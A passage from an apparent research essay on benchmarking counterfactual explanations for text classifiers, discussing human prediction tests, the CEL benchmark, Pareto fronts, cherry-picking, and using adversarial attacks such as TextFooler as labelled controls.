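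Human readers seem to gain less from explanations than model readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports average gains of about 30 points for a weaker judge model and 15 for a stronger one. The 28 human participants improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. The comparison is rough because the participants saw only a subset of the questions. But on that subset, the judge agreed with their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.

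The participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Some abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. An evaluation should therefore record confidence along with accuracy, especially for methods that produce fluent text (inference).

A human prediction test needs about 390 predictions in each condition to reliably detect an improvement from 50% to 60%, and about 9,200 to detect the two-point improvement above. A test of practical size can therefore detect a benefit only from edits that improve readers' predictions a good deal.

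Large language models can answer the same question differently each time, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 30 responses before and after each edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. After the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. A flip rate for such models could use similar thresholds.

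A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 edits, cost $1 to $2, so establishing what the model does is cheap compared with establishing what a text means. They also gave a predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity. None improved its predictions, which is a useful sign that the test can return a negative result.

### Lessons from a benchmark for tables

Researchers who explain decisions about tabular data have standardised their comparisons further. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, using the same data splits, classifiers and preprocessing throughout. It reports success rate, distance, number of features changed and plausibility separately. No method was best on every measure, and the researchers recommend choosing one to suit the application.

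CADEX, one of the 14 methods, builds its explanations from what its makers called constrained adversarial examples. Furman and colleagues list it as an ordinary explanation method. It found the closest counterfactuals, but they were less plausible than those of the leading methods, and it succeeded less often on data that mixed numbers and categories. Critics of attacks would predict roughly these results. However, nobody checked whether the people in the altered records deserved their new outcomes, so the benchmark can't show how many of the results from CADEX, or any other method, are adversarial.

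A text benchmark could reuse much of the protocol by fixing its data and classifiers, testing more than one classifier, and judging plausibility against real texts that the model gives the target label. The treatment of constraints transfers less well. A bank can prevent a method from changing an applicant's age, because the applicant can't change it. A text benchmark could just as easily forbid changes to "him" and "her", but this would remove the edits that reveal a bias. An auditor looking for bias would therefore need different settings from an applicant looking for advice.

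Reporting separate scores can leave a user without a single best method. Stefanowski points out that many scores for counterfactuals conflict, and suggests a Pareto front, which keeps every option that no other option beats on all scores. He and his colleagues used this to choose among explanations of a single decision. If it were used to compare methods, it would keep both GBDA and MiCE on SNLI, since GBDA leads on every measure except text quality. This is less misleading than an average rank, but it becomes less useful as scores are added, because almost every method is best on some score. Stefanowski and his colleagues pick one option from the front with a formula that ignores the user's preferences. That is a drawback here, because the choice should depend on whether the user wants to attack or to explain.

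A benchmark also needs a rule for which edit it scores. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that even a single method can return several different explanations of the same decision. Someone who chose among "hated", "cherished" and "her" after seeing the results could make a method look like an explainer or an attack. Benchmark designers should decide in advance whether to score the first edit or all of them (inference).

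### Three designs

| Design | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave attacks out | none | misses adversarial edits made by explanation methods |
| Include an attack as a labelled control | one more program, and human labels for a sample of edits | a badly chosen attack makes a poor score look sound |
| Run two tracks | human labels for each new method, and a prediction test | expensive, and people may add the two results together |

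Leaving out attack methods takes little effort and is easy to explain, and it suits a comparison meant only to help people choose an explanation tool. But the benchmark still includes adversarial edits made by explanation methods such as MiCE, and it loses a useful check on its scores.

An evaluation can check its scores by including the attack as a labelled control, which runs on the same texts as everything else but gets no rank. If the attack beats the explanation methods on some score, that score probably measures something other than explanation. Poché and colleagues' dummy explanation worked this way, exposing a fault in the test when it won. GBDA's results on SNLI would have cast the same doubt on most of the usual scores.

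Some attacks make better controls than others. HotFlip often failed to change the classifier's label on SST-2, so an explanation method could beat it without being any good. BAE reverses the meaning of many texts, so some of its edits are decent explanations. TextFooler would be a better control because it seldom changes the true label. A second control should cover the opposite failure, fluent edits that don't help explain the model's decisions, and a generator with no access to the classifier would produce such edits (inference).

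A two-track design evaluates every method on both tracks, whatever its makers intended. One track counts edits that flip the model's prediction without changing the true label, and the other measures how much the edits help readers predict the model's behavior. The "her" edit can rightly score on both.

Purkayastha and colleagues' study comes close to this arrangement. They gave six language models 150 medical exam questions. In one test, each model had to make a small, realistic change to a case so that a different answer became right. Doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, for example, doubles the correct dose of heparin. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. The other test added a description of the patient's race and sex to the start of an otherwise unchanged case, and the models changed their answers in 20% of 5,400 comparisons. A combined score would have mixed changes that should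 alter the answer with changes that mostly should not.

The study also shows why two tracks still need human labels. The added descriptions gave a default age of 45, even when the case that followed was about a newborn. Some of the changed answers may therefore have been sensible responses to a patient description that was now different or confusing, and nobody with medical training checked whether they were.

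For most research groups, the labelled control is probably the best use of labelling effort. It needs perhaps 100 human labels per method, and groups can then run a small prediction test on the two or three methods that look most promising. The full two-track design makes more sense for a shared benchmark that companies or regulators will use to choose tools, because the harm from a misleading ranking would outweigh the effort of labelling.
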